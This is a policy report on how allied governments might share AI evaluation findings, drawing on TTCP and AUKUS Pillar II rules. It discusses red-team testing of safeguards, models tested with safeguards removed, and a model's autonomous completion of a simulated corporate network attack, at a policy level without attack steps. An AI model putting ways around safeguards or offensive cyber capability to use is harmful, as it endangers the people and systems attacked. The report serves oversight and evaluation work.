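# Sharing AI Evaluation Findings Between Allied Governments: What TTCP and AUKUS Pillar II Show

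## The partnerships, the AI institutes and the terms

Several governments now test advanced AI models, in some cases before the public can use them. An evaluation finding consists of the test score, the method, the test items, records of the runs and, at times, a weakness that the developer did not know about. Allied governments have good reason to want each other's findings, because their citizens and adversaries use many of the same models. But a finding that helps one government guard against a danger may help someone else cause it, so they also have good reason to be careful about sharing.

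Governments have little experience sharing findings about AI but extensive experience sharing defence science, most of it through two arrangements. In The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), five countries exchange military research under rules that go back to the Cold War. In AUKUS Pillar II, three of those five have worked together on advanced military technology since 2021.

### Three partnerships with overlapping members

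TTCP links the defence research establishments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began with a British and American declaration in October 1957; Canada joined at once, Australia in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969. Its rulebook (The Technical Cooperation Program, 2009) limits it to science and technology for conventional (non-atomic) defence, from basic research to technology demonstrations. Members swap technical reports, pool data, open their test ranges to each other, and transfer equipment and software. They also agree on common methods for running tests and judging the results, the part of their work closest to AI evaluation. More than 2,000 scientists and engineers take part, according to the Office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering's *R&E, FVEY partners discuss S&T collaboration at annual Technology Cooperation Program meeting*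 (2023).

AUKUS is a security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pillar I is to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced capabilities. *AUKUS Pillar 2* (Parrish and Nicastro, 2023), a briefing for the US Congress, listed eight working groups. Six deal with technologies: AI and autonomy, quantum technologies, undersea systems, electronic warfare, advanced cyber, and hypersonic and counter-hypersonic weapons. The other two deal with innovation and information sharing. Parrish and Nicastro expected the groups to exchange controlled technical information and staff, run joint research and testing, and perhaps buy equipment together. The Australian Department of Defence's page *AUKUS advanced capabilities*, which dates from after the ministers' meeting of May 2026, still lists the same six technologies.

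Pillar II is closer to military operations than TTCP is. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026), David Nockels, the official who leads the work in Canberra, described a July 2025 exercise in which the partners ran AI algorithms on an Australian P-8 maritime patrol aircraft. The algorithms helped process data from the three countries' sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. Nockels offered this as one of the few examples he could give, because much of Pillar II is classified. Outsiders see only what the governments choose to release, so it is hard to judge how freely the partners share. *AUKUS States Advance Their Partnership* (2025), a note on international law, recorded talks with Japan, Canada, New Zealand and South Korea about joining particular projects, but the partnership itself still has only three members.

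Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the same five states that make up TTCP. It centres on the exchange of signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) under the UKUSA Agreement. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the Pentagon's research office calls TTCP a science and technology alliance among the Five Eyes nations. But TTCP has its own memorandum of understanding, its own limits on what a recipient may do with information, and a governing body of senior defence science officials.

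Membership of either partnership also does not give a government a general right to see other members' information. The US Department of Defense's *The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP)* (2012), an instruction to the department's own staff, permits classified exchanges only when they are clearly in the best interests of the United States and comply with National Disclosure Policy, the American rules on which military secrets may go to which governments. When an official in London wants to send Ottawa a finding about an AI model, somebody has to name the specific agreement that covers it, not just invoke "Five Eyes", and that agreement's rules then apply.

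### What an AI evaluation is, and who runs it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold.

Scale AI built DualChem, a chemistry test, with the US government's AI testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its 600 questions cover topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, which are dual-use because the same process may produce a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly. When models recognised a question as potentially dual-use, they still answered in most cases. These figures are Scale's own. Scale keeps the questions private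 because a model trained on them would score well without having the skill.

The parts of a single test like this differ widely in sensitivity. Scale could publish the average score with little risk. The questions lose their value once they circulate. A full record of the answers might include chemistry that nobody should share. A developer would want to fix the tendency to answer despite a warning sign, and a malicious user would want to exploit it.

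*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, mentions several kinds of evaluation that do not resemble a written exam. They include red-team testing, in which testers attack a model's safeguards; agentic evaluations, in which the model carries out a task over many steps; and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform with the model's help than without it.

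In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this work. It was founded in 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. UK AISI reported early on that it had tested several models before their deployment, signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart and begun joint testing with it. Testing a model before deployment depends on pre-release access, which is a developer's permission for a government to examine the model before the public can use it.

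The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change fits the president's order that federal agencies stop writing "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware covered in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The centre has remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards agency, throughout.

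NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It coordinates with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. It is also meant to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and promote US leadership in international standards. The mandate includes no duty to pass findings to allies, so any sharing must depend on some other agreement or on goodwill.

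Both institutes belong to a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Just before it met in San Francisco that month, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended that it concentrate on urgent work that benefits from being done jointly, such as common standards. The network has largely followed that course. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects the network's focus on the science of measurement.

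The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It includes every TTCP country except New Zealand, and its other six members belong to neither TTCP nor Five Eyes. A channel built for either the Network or TTCP would therefore leave out part of the other.

So far, the Network has published only methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the Network's first best-practice document, which advises evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper logs. That document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), is publicly available and marked OFFICIAL, a low grade for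 routine government business. Agreeing on how to test is useful groundwork, but it is much easier than sharing test results with nine other governments.

| Body | Members | Subject | Legal basis | Highest sensitivity handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTCP | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK, US | Non-atomic defence science and technology | Memorandum of understanding of 1995, as amended | SECRET as a rule; TOP SECRET if the members supplying the information agree |
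| AUKUS Pillar II | Australia, UK, US | Advanced military capabilities | Joint announcement of September 2021, with arrangements for particular projects | Classified |
| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK, US | Intelligence | UKUSA Agreement and related arrangements | Classified intelligence |
| The Network | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, UK, US | Methods of AI evaluation | Joint statement by the members | OFFICIAL, in its published guidance |

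The legal basis of these bodies is not always public. When a journalist asked about New Zealand's defence science agreements, the New Zealand Defence Force pointed to the TTCP memorandum online but withheld the details of four other technology-sharing agreements on security grounds (*OIA 2024 5208 Defence Science and Technology MOU*, 2025). TTCP is unusually easy to study, which is one reason to start with it, but it may not be typical.

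### Four terms that decide whether information can move

Classification is the marking of official information that needs protection for national security. SECRET and TOP SECRET are the upper grades. Unclassified information may also be restricted. TTCP calls it "controlled unclassified information" when national law or regulation limits its distribution.

Releasability is whether an official may give a piece of controlled information to foreign governments, and to which ones. The US marking NOFORN prohibits release to any foreign government or foreign national. For classified information that can be shared, US officials make a formal foreign disclosure decision that specifies the information and the government that may receive it.

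Originator control means a recipient may not pass information on without the consent of the body that produced it. TTCP applies this principle to sharing with third parties. A member needs written permission before giving them TTCP information, and if several members produced the information together, each must agree.

Export control laws require a government's permission before goods, software, services or technical data with military uses can be sent abroad. The main American rules for defence items are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), from which Australia and Britain have had a broad exemption since 2024.

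Each of these restrictions applies separately. An unclassified technical document may still need an export licence, and a report that the United States has cleared for release to Australia may still carry a ban on sharing it with Japan.

### What makes one institution a precedent for another

A defence arrangement that has worked for sixty years may still be a poor model for AI. Four tests help to judge whether it fits: whether the defence and AI institutions face a similar problem, whether a similar kind of owner holds the information, whether a leak would do about as much harm, and whether the work moves at a similar speed. These tests are a working aid with no official standing, and a precedent may meet each of them only in part. A precedent that fails one can still be useful, and the failure shows where the borrowed rule needs changing.

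TTCP addresses a problem similar to the one AI institutes face. Its founders reasoned that no country could pay for all the defence research it needed, and the programme exists to avoid duplicated work and find gaps. AI institutes that test the same few models could also duplicate each other's work. Pillar II is a looser fit because its partners mostly treat AI as equipment to put into service, while evaluators try to measure a model's dangers.

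The comparison with TTCP is weakest on ownership. TTCP's parties are defence ministries and forces, which own much of what they exchange. When a contractor does the work, the contracting agency is supposed to negotiate for the right to share the results under TTCP's rulebook. A frontier model usually belongs to a company that has voluntarily agreed to give a government access. The government may own its test questions and its written assessment, but the developer can reasonably claim a say over sharing details of the model's inner workings or of an unrepaired flaw. TTCP respects proprietary rights in the reports its members circulate, but it was not designed for cases in which a private firm controls what is being tested. Allied access to the models became a separate subject of dispute in 2026.

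The harm from a leak depends on who could use the information and for how long. If a hostile navy learns a sonar's limits, it gains an advantage that may last until the equipment leaves service. If a method for getting round a model's safeguards leaks, anyone with an account can try it, but the developer may be able to fix the weakness within days. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files, the developer cannot fix the copies already downloaded. Leaked test questions do less obvious harm, by making later scores meaningless. Rules for military secrets may therefore be too strict for some parts of a finding and too lax for others.

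How much speed matters depends on what is being shared. TTCP runs on a yearly cycle that leads up to a meeting of its heads each autumn, and the United States typically takes three to six months to process a transfer of equipment or material, which may include software packages. A developer can replace its leading model in that time. Some evaluation work is also slow. Scale and the American institute announced their partnership in February 2025 and published DualChem, the partnership's first product, more than a year and a half later. A channel that works at TTCP's pace could carry a test method of that kind to an ally while the method was still useful, but a newly discovered way round a model's safeguards would probably be out of date, or already in use, by the time it arrived.

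## Setting up a standing agreement: how TTCP works

TTCP's members settled the general terms for sharing information once, including who may take part, who pays and what a recipient may do with the information. Scientists work within those terms, so although TTCP may be slow, its members do not negotiate a new agreement each time one of them wants to send the others a report. AI institutes have settled much less in advance in their published agreements with each other.

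### From a declaration to a memorandum

On 25 October 1957 the American president and the British prime minister issued a Declaration of Common Purpose. They called national self-sufficiency outdated and promised to combine resources and share tasks. According to the rulebook of The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), the two countries and Canada then revived a ministerial body, the Combined Policy Committee, and gave it one subcommittee for atomic matters and another for non-atomic military research. The heads of national defence research sat on the non-atomic subcommittee, which became TTCP after Australia and New Zealand joined in the 1960s.

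The programme ran on this declaration for 38 years. In 1994 its members learned of an American legal interpretation under which every US defence arrangement needed a formal memorandum of understanding. The five defence establishments signed one in Melbourne in October 1995 and amended it in 2000 and 2005. The members had therefore established working habits long before they had a detailed legal text. AI institutes might find that somewhat reassuring, though the 1957 partners were rebuilding a committee they had used before, while the oldest AI institutes date only from 2023.

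It is not entirely clear how far the memorandum legally binds its members. TTCP (2004) called it "the legal document that allows TTCP to operate" on its public website. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, in *Executive Agreements Database, Statement Regarding Memorandum of Understanding Among The United States*, include it in a collection of US executive agreements, which are international agreements that a president makes without a Senate vote on a treaty. Its inclusion suggests, but doesn't prove, that Washington regards it as binding.

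### Who decides what

Each member of The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) appoints one principal, usually the head of its defence science organisation. Under the program's rulebook, the principals have no permanent head and make joint decisions unanimously, so New Zealand's consent counts as much as America's. They meet once a year to choose subjects and approve the programme of work. The minutes of that meeting give officials enough authority to act without a further agreement.

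Although TTCP requires unanimity, a formal project needs approval only from the members taking part, so two countries can go ahead while the other three stay out. Without this exception, one reluctant member could stop everything.

The principals' deputies run the programme from day to day. They work in Washington, mostly as science counsellors at their embassies. Australia and New Zealand share a deputy. The deputies meet at least four times a year and deal with problems that the scientists cannot resolve. A small secretariat keeps the records.

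Below them are the subject groups. The eleven groups in 2009 covered subjects such as sensors, materials, electronic warfare, and chemical, biological and radiological defence. None was specifically for AI, though TTCP has since run trials of AI and autonomy. Each group has an executive chair, who looks after the common interest, and a national representative from each participating country, who looks after that country's interest.

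The groups set up technical panels and action groups to do the scientific work. A technical panel is a standing team that usually has three to six assignments in progress. An action group takes on one specific problem and disbands when it finishes. The US Department of Defense's instruction on TTCP generally limits action groups to two years.

AI institutes could use both kinds of team. Tests for dangerous chemistry knowledge need regular revision as models improve, so a standing panel would suit them. An action group would be better for a narrow question, such as why two institutes got different scores from the same model.

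### How a proposal becomes shared work

The groups first compare the members' national research programmes to find overlaps and gaps. When a panel finds a promising topic, its chair writes a short proposal for the national representatives. If they agree, each country does its share of the work and passes the results to the others. Work can start before the principals' next annual meeting, where they may redirect it.

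The rulebook of The Technical Cooperation Program illustrates how members divide work with a sample mandate for a panel that predicts how chemical and biological agents spread through the air. In the sample, Canada develops a computer model of wind in cities, Britain studies the effect of obstacles in a wind tunnel, and all the members run experiments in a water channel. The panel's chair has 45 days after a task ends to submit an outcome report and a technical report.

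For the most part, the standing agreement permits scientists to cooperate but does not oblige them to. Members do most of this work on a "best efforts" basis, which means that no country has a binding duty to deliver. Each pays for its own part and accepts the risk to its own people and equipment. When one member lends a scientist to another, the home country generally pays the salary and relocation costs, and the host pays for the work itself. The American instruction also lets any part of the Defense Department decline to participate if it sees no benefit to US interests.

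Under the memorandum, members should exchange information of roughly equal value, but the balance applies to TTCP as a whole over a reasonable period. A country that receives more than it gives on sensors can make up for it in another field or another year. This probably saves a lot of bargaining. A similar rule would help AI institutes with little access to unreleased models, because they could contribute test questions, language skills or specialist knowledge instead.

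If money has to pass between countries, or if one member's withdrawal would wreck the project, the participants sign a Project Arrangement, which binds them under international law. In it they agree on fair shares of the costs and results, and on management and security. An arrangement typically takes 9 to 18 months to prepare and approve. That would be too slow for testing a new frontier model, so AI institutes would have to do most of their joint work on a best-efforts basis.

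### Who may use the results

TTCP's rules on using information are much stricter than its rules on doing the work. The rules on use depend on whether the information is "background", which comes from outside the shared activity, or "foreground", which comes from the activity itself. Foreground information may belong to one country or to several jointly. The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

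| Information | AI example | What the recipient may do with it | Who may release it further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, sent in a simple exchange | A report on an earlier test | Study and evaluate it; any other use needs written permission | The country that supplied it |
| Background, supplied for a shared activity | Private test questions lent for a joint test | Use it to carry out that activity | The country that supplied it |
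| Foreground from one country | One institute's results in a joint test | Use it for defence purposes | The country that produced it |
| Foreground produced jointly | The combined analysis | Use it for defence purposes | All the contributing countries together |

"Defence purposes" covers any use by or for the members' armed forces, and also any lawful use by or for their governments in the interest of national security and civil defence. It excludes arms sales and other transfers. A civilian AI institute that received a TTCP report could probably use it to warn other parts of its own government about a security threat.

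It is less clear whether the institute could give the report to an AI developer to fix a weakness. The standard marking on TTCP reports confines them to the recipient governments and their defence contractors. Any other disclosure needs written consent from all five governments. Developers are often the only people who can fix the problem, so an agreement between AI institutes should list repair as a permitted purpose.

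The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) can bring in companies, but the approval they need depends on their nationality. Its rulebook lets a company from a member country see TTCP information if the company signs a confidentiality contract and the national representatives of the participating countries consent. A company from outside the five member countries needs authorisation from all five principals or their delegates. According to the rulebook, multinational corporations are "likely to defy easy categorization", and some AI developers would be hard to categorise for the same reason.

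TTCP reports normally go to all five member countries, but members can restrict a report to fewer by issuing it as a Limited Release Technical Report. TTCP discourages this unless national disclosure policy, proprietary rights or some other compelling reason requires it.

### What the American instruction permits

The memorandum sets the terms among the five members, but each government also has rules for its own officials. A US Department of Defense instruction, DoDI 3100.08, directs American defence bodies to cooperate with TTCP countries "to the greatest degree possible" on the "defense technology base". This term covers basic research, along with applied research and technology development for military systems in general. It also covers prototypes and tests that show whether an idea is feasible.

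The defense technology base excludes development and engineering for specific military systems, but the instruction permits exchanges about engineering for generic systems. American scientists could therefore discuss how well a type of algorithm detects submarines, but would normally need another agreement to discuss the detailed engineering of the version fitted to a particular aircraft. One of TTCP's secondary aims is to recommend such agreements when a subject doesn't suit the programme.

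This boundary is not entirely clear for AI evaluation. A method for testing whether models can help with a cyberattack looks like general research, at least if a defence body has a use for it. A weakness in one company's chatbot is much more specific, but the chatbot isn't a military system. The instruction does not cover such cases, and officials would probably want legal advice before sharing a finding like this through TTCP.

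Because the instruction is subordinate to US disclosure policy, officials who send classified information through TTCP still need authority to release it. They must record the disclosures they make and the requests they refuse. AI institutes would benefit from doing the same, because they could then see which kinds of finding are regularly refused release.

The instruction dates from August 2012 and replaced one from 1973. Its latest amendment, in October 2018, only moved responsibility for it to another office. The Department of Defense's list of instructions, which includes entries from August 2026, has no newer version, so American officials still use a text written before governments began testing frontier models.

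### What the AI institutes agreed in 2024

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the institutes' plans to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, work together on technical research and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. By choosing a public model, the institutes avoided the harder question of what to do with findings from pre-release access.

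The summary uses the word "intend" throughout, and the minister who signed the memorandum also used it in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). Governments commonly choose this verb when they do not want to create legal obligations, so the memorandum is best read as a statement of plans. The UK government's announcement, *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024), made the memorandum sound firmer by promising "expert personnel exchanges", which the summary says the institutes only intend to "explore".

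The institutes intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", in accordance with national laws, regulations and contracts. Because of the reference to contracts, the memorandum does not override an institute's access agreement with a developer if that agreement forbids the institute to share what it learns.

TTCP members are supposed to deal with this problem earlier, by securing sharing rights when they hire a contractor. AI institutes could likewise ask developers to accept sharing with named allies before testing begins. Some developers would probably refuse or insist on approving each disclosure, but the institutes would at least know in advance which findings they could send.

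| Question | TTCP | US–UK memorandum, as summarised by the UK government |
|---|---|---|
| Must the parties do the work? | Usually best efforts; Project Arrangements are binding | The parties "intend" to do it |
| What may a recipient do with the information? | Permitted uses depend on the type of information | Not mentioned |
| May a recipient pass it on? | Only with written permission | Not mentioned |
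| How do the parties protect sensitive but unclassified information? | A marking that limits access and use | Not mentioned, beyond general compliance with laws, regulations and contracts |
| May they exchange classified information? | Yes, normally up to SECRET | Not mentioned |
| Who owns or controls joint results? | The contributing countries decide together on further release | Not mentioned |
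| Who pays? | Each member pays for its own part unless a project has other terms | Not mentioned |
| Who settles problems? | The deputies, then the principals | Not mentioned |

TTCP has rules for handling information after it arrives, but the memorandum's summary mentions none. Without such rules, a British official who sends a sensitive finding to the American institute has to ask each time whether it may go to another agency, a developer or a third country, and may decide that it is easier not to send it. The lack of a binding promise to do joint research is probably a smaller weakness, since most TTCP work has no such promise either.

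The two governments that signed the memorandum said they would develop similar collaborations with other countries, and Britain and Canada have since formed their own partnership. If such agreements multiply without common rules on how findings can be used and passed on, an institute could receive two findings about the same model and have to treat them differently.

### Does a standing agreement produce results or meetings?

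TTCP could be criticised for mainly producing more bureaucracy, and its history offers some support for this. The programme grew from 8 groups in 1958 to 17 in 1971, and those groups oversaw 100 panels and working groups. The members concluded that it had become too large and that some of its activities had little value. After a full review, they issued a new policy in March 1972 that limited staff and money to areas where all members could expect a substantial benefit.

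The review may not have reduced the number of bodies permanently. In 2009, most of the eleven groups had between six and ten panels and action groups, according to the rulebook of The Technical Cooperation Program. That is roughly 66 to 110 bodies in total, which may have been close to the number before the review. If each met once a year, there would be as many meetings, in addition to those of the groups, the deputies and the principals.

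TTCP has several rules to keep this under control. Business meetings should last no more than five working days, including local visits. National leaders must confirm that a panel's agenda justifies a meeting, and groups are supposed to work by correspondence when they can. A symposium must lead to an explicit outcome. Each year the groups review their panels and rate their own relevance, excellence, adaptability and productivity as green, yellow or red. These measures are sensible, but the groups have an obvious reason to rate themselves generously.

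The better reply is to point to what TTCP has produced, such as GUIDEx, a guide to designing and running defence experiments. TTCP released it without restriction because it was valuable to researchers elsewhere. GUIDEx is also the closest match to AI institutes' joint work so far, because it teaches a method and contains no secret results. The rulebook also cites 2005 trials concerning MANPADS, or shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, as rapid work with "operationally useful outcomes". Other reports cover heat-resistant coatings and stronger surfaces for engine parts.

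These examples show that the programme can produce useful work, but not how often. The rulebook's sample list of publications from the materials group has seven entries, and only two have plainly technical titles. Most of the others are minutes, annual reports or plans. The list is meant to illustrate a format, so it isn't a fair measure of TTCP's output, but it shows how easily administrative documents can inflate a publication count. The awards and case studies on TTCP's website would overstate how often its work is useful, because TTCP selected them as successes.

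Members evidently still think the programme is worth the effort. The DSTG's *The Technical Cooperation Program*, an undated page from Australia's defence science agency, describes TTCP as the country's most important link to its partners' defence laboratories. The agency contributes to about 60 specialist areas and says TTCP extends members' research at minimal cost. It gives no figures, and it is not a neutral judge because it takes part in the programme.

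Better evidence would come from comparing the time and money spent with the work that members put into use or avoided duplicating. The American instruction already requires a yearly evaluation of TTCP's resources and effectiveness. AI institutes could build a similar check into their own agreements from the start. They could also give every working group an end date, so that its members have to justify continuing.

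## Deciding which parts of an evaluation finding to share

Even with a good agreement already in place, an official who wants to warn an ally about an AI model has to decide what to send. The evaluation score may fit in one sentence, but the records behind it may be very long and include a working method of attack.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed that officials ask whether the information includes a company's proprietary material, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable system or misuse one. If the answer to both is no, the British and American institutes should share it with the Network by default. Thurnherr put evaluation standards and testing software in this group. If the answer to either is a clear yes, the institutes should keep it from the Network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. Officials should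 decide less clear cases individually.

This proposal is a sensible start, but it comes from one researcher, Thurnherr, who acknowledged that its categories are broad. An "evaluation result", for example, could be a percentage or the full record of a simulated attack. Officials can more easily decide what to share if they split each finding into its parts.

### Six parts of a finding

Held-out test items are questions or tasks that evaluators keep private, like those in DualChem. A transcript is the record of what a model read, wrote and did during a test.

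| Part | Who controls it | What a leak would cost | What an ally could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | The institute that ran the test, within any promises to the developer | Little after the model's release; before it, rivals may learn what a developer is about to launch | Warn its own agencies and decide what to test next |
| Method | The institute | Little for the general design; more for techniques that draw out dangerous abilities | Judge the result and build a comparable test |
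| Held-out test items | Whoever wrote them, often an institute or its contractor | Later scores may mean nothing | Repeat the test, or run it on other models |
| Transcripts | The institute, usually with some claim by the developer | Attackers may get usable instructions, and developers may get the answers | Check the scoring and see where the model failed |
| Specific weaknesses | The institute that found them and the developer that must fix them | Attackers can use them until the developer fixes them | Protect its own systems and check other models for the same flaw |
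| Access to the model | The developer | Someone may steal the model or misuse a version without safeguards | Run its own tests |

The table lists who controls each part because legal ownership often doesn't determine who can share it. An institute may own its transcripts but have promised the developer not to circulate them.

This material also contains governments' own secrets. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A test question about a chemical weapon may reveal what its authors know about that weapon. Officials might therefore have to restrict a test item even if no AI company objects to sharing it.

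The decision also depends on timing. Thurnherr would withhold a result from the Network until the developer releases the model, then decide case by case whether to share it. This protects the developer's commercial plans, but an ally may need a warning most before the release, when it still has time to prepare. An alarming result may therefore justify telling one or two close allies early, even if the other Network members have to wait.

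### What the developer controls

Government testers depend heavily on developers for access and information. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the two bodies versions of its models with full safeguards and with none, documents on how the safeguards work, and a record of known vulnerabilities. They could also see live scores from its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. The testers reported the weaknesses they found to Anthropic, which fixed some and redesigned its safeguards in response to another. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also given the governments access to training data.

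The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* acknowledges that the institute's evaluations benefited from non-public tools and safeguard details. A full report on a weakness would probably describe some of this proprietary material. The institute could remove that material before sending the report to an ally, but the ally might then be unable to check whether other models have the same weakness.

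Developers can also influence where a finding goes even when they own none of it, because most of their cooperation is voluntary. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It runs for three years and is not legally binding. Thurnherr warned that companies might withhold information from an institute that shared too much, and that the institute might not know what to ask for.

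But the companies have reasons to keep cooperating. Anthropic said it valued the testers' expertise in national security, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). UK AISI already publishes scores for named models, and developers still give it access. Developers would probably accept governments exchanging scores and general methods more readily than transcripts or unrepaired flaws.

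Companies' written promises about what they will tell governments are mostly vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard to know what they would do. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give these policies to the EU AI Office, and California requires large developers to publish theirs. But the policies describe how a company plans to manage risk, so an ally would still need the results of particular tests.

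Developers may soon have to tell governments more. In October 2026 the US president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. OpenAI has also agreed to let four private evaluators examine its systems. They may see unfinished models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI said that access would depend on what each evaluation needed, so the company evidently still has a large say in what outsiders see.

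### The American agreements of May 2026

In May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, and experts from other American agencies can contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce.

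CAISI made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported.

These conditions affect what the centre can share. A test without safeguards shows what a model can do, but a member of the public might get much less from the released version, so an ally that received only the score could overestimate the immediate danger. The transcripts would also be more sensitive than usual, because a model without safeguards rarely refuses a request. If the evaluators worked in a classified setting, some of their records would probably need a formal release decision before going abroad.

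NIST described the agreements as supporting "information-sharing", but this appears to mean sharing between developers and American agencies. Its announcement mentions no allied government.

Allies cannot count on learning the results or methods from publications either. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In the summer, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Its cyber office later declined to release key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An ally may therefore need a restricted channel even for the least sensitive parts of an American finding.

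Defence scientists usually need permission from fewer outside parties, because their governments own much of what they exchange. A navy that tests a sonar it commissioned may need the contractor's consent to share some design details, but its own officials can decide on most of the rest. When an AI institute asks a developer for permission to share, it should list the six parts separately, because the company might let it share a score but not the transcripts.

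The agreements between institutes don't yet seem to go into this much detail. Britain and Australia signed one in May 2026. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share good testing practice and information about AI capabilities and risks. The overview does not mention test items, transcripts or access to models. Some findings do reach allies, since the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* includes "international counterparts" among the groups UK AISI uses its results with.

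### What "3 out of 10" leaves out

The UK AI Security Institute's April 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how little a headline can convey. The institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

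An ally that received only this figure might conclude that the model succeeds 30% of the time. Ten attempts are too few to be that precise. Wilson's method gives a range of plausible success rates and works reasonably well for small samples. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

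With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this comes to 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. The width matters because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt is independent, five attempts would produce at least one success about 43% of the time at the bottom of the range and 99% at the top.

Even this range accounts only for chance on one network. Mythos Preview did not finish UK AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

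The ally would also need to know the test conditions. UK AISI told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. The model was still improving near that limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced a better score. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so UK AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

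The score can also depend on the software around the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that evaluators originally ran The Last Ones using a standard agent program with hacking tools from Kali Linux. An ally with a better agent program might get a higher score from the same model.

The headline also leaves out the seven failed attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, or roughly 220 in total. The three full successes account for 96 of those, so the failures averaged about 18 steps. That is only slightly more than the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the attempts it finished.

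UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. An ally should not add this result to the earlier one, because the attempts came from two different versions of the model. Adding them would give 9 of 20, or 45%, with a narrower range of about 26% to 66%, but that rate would not describe either version.

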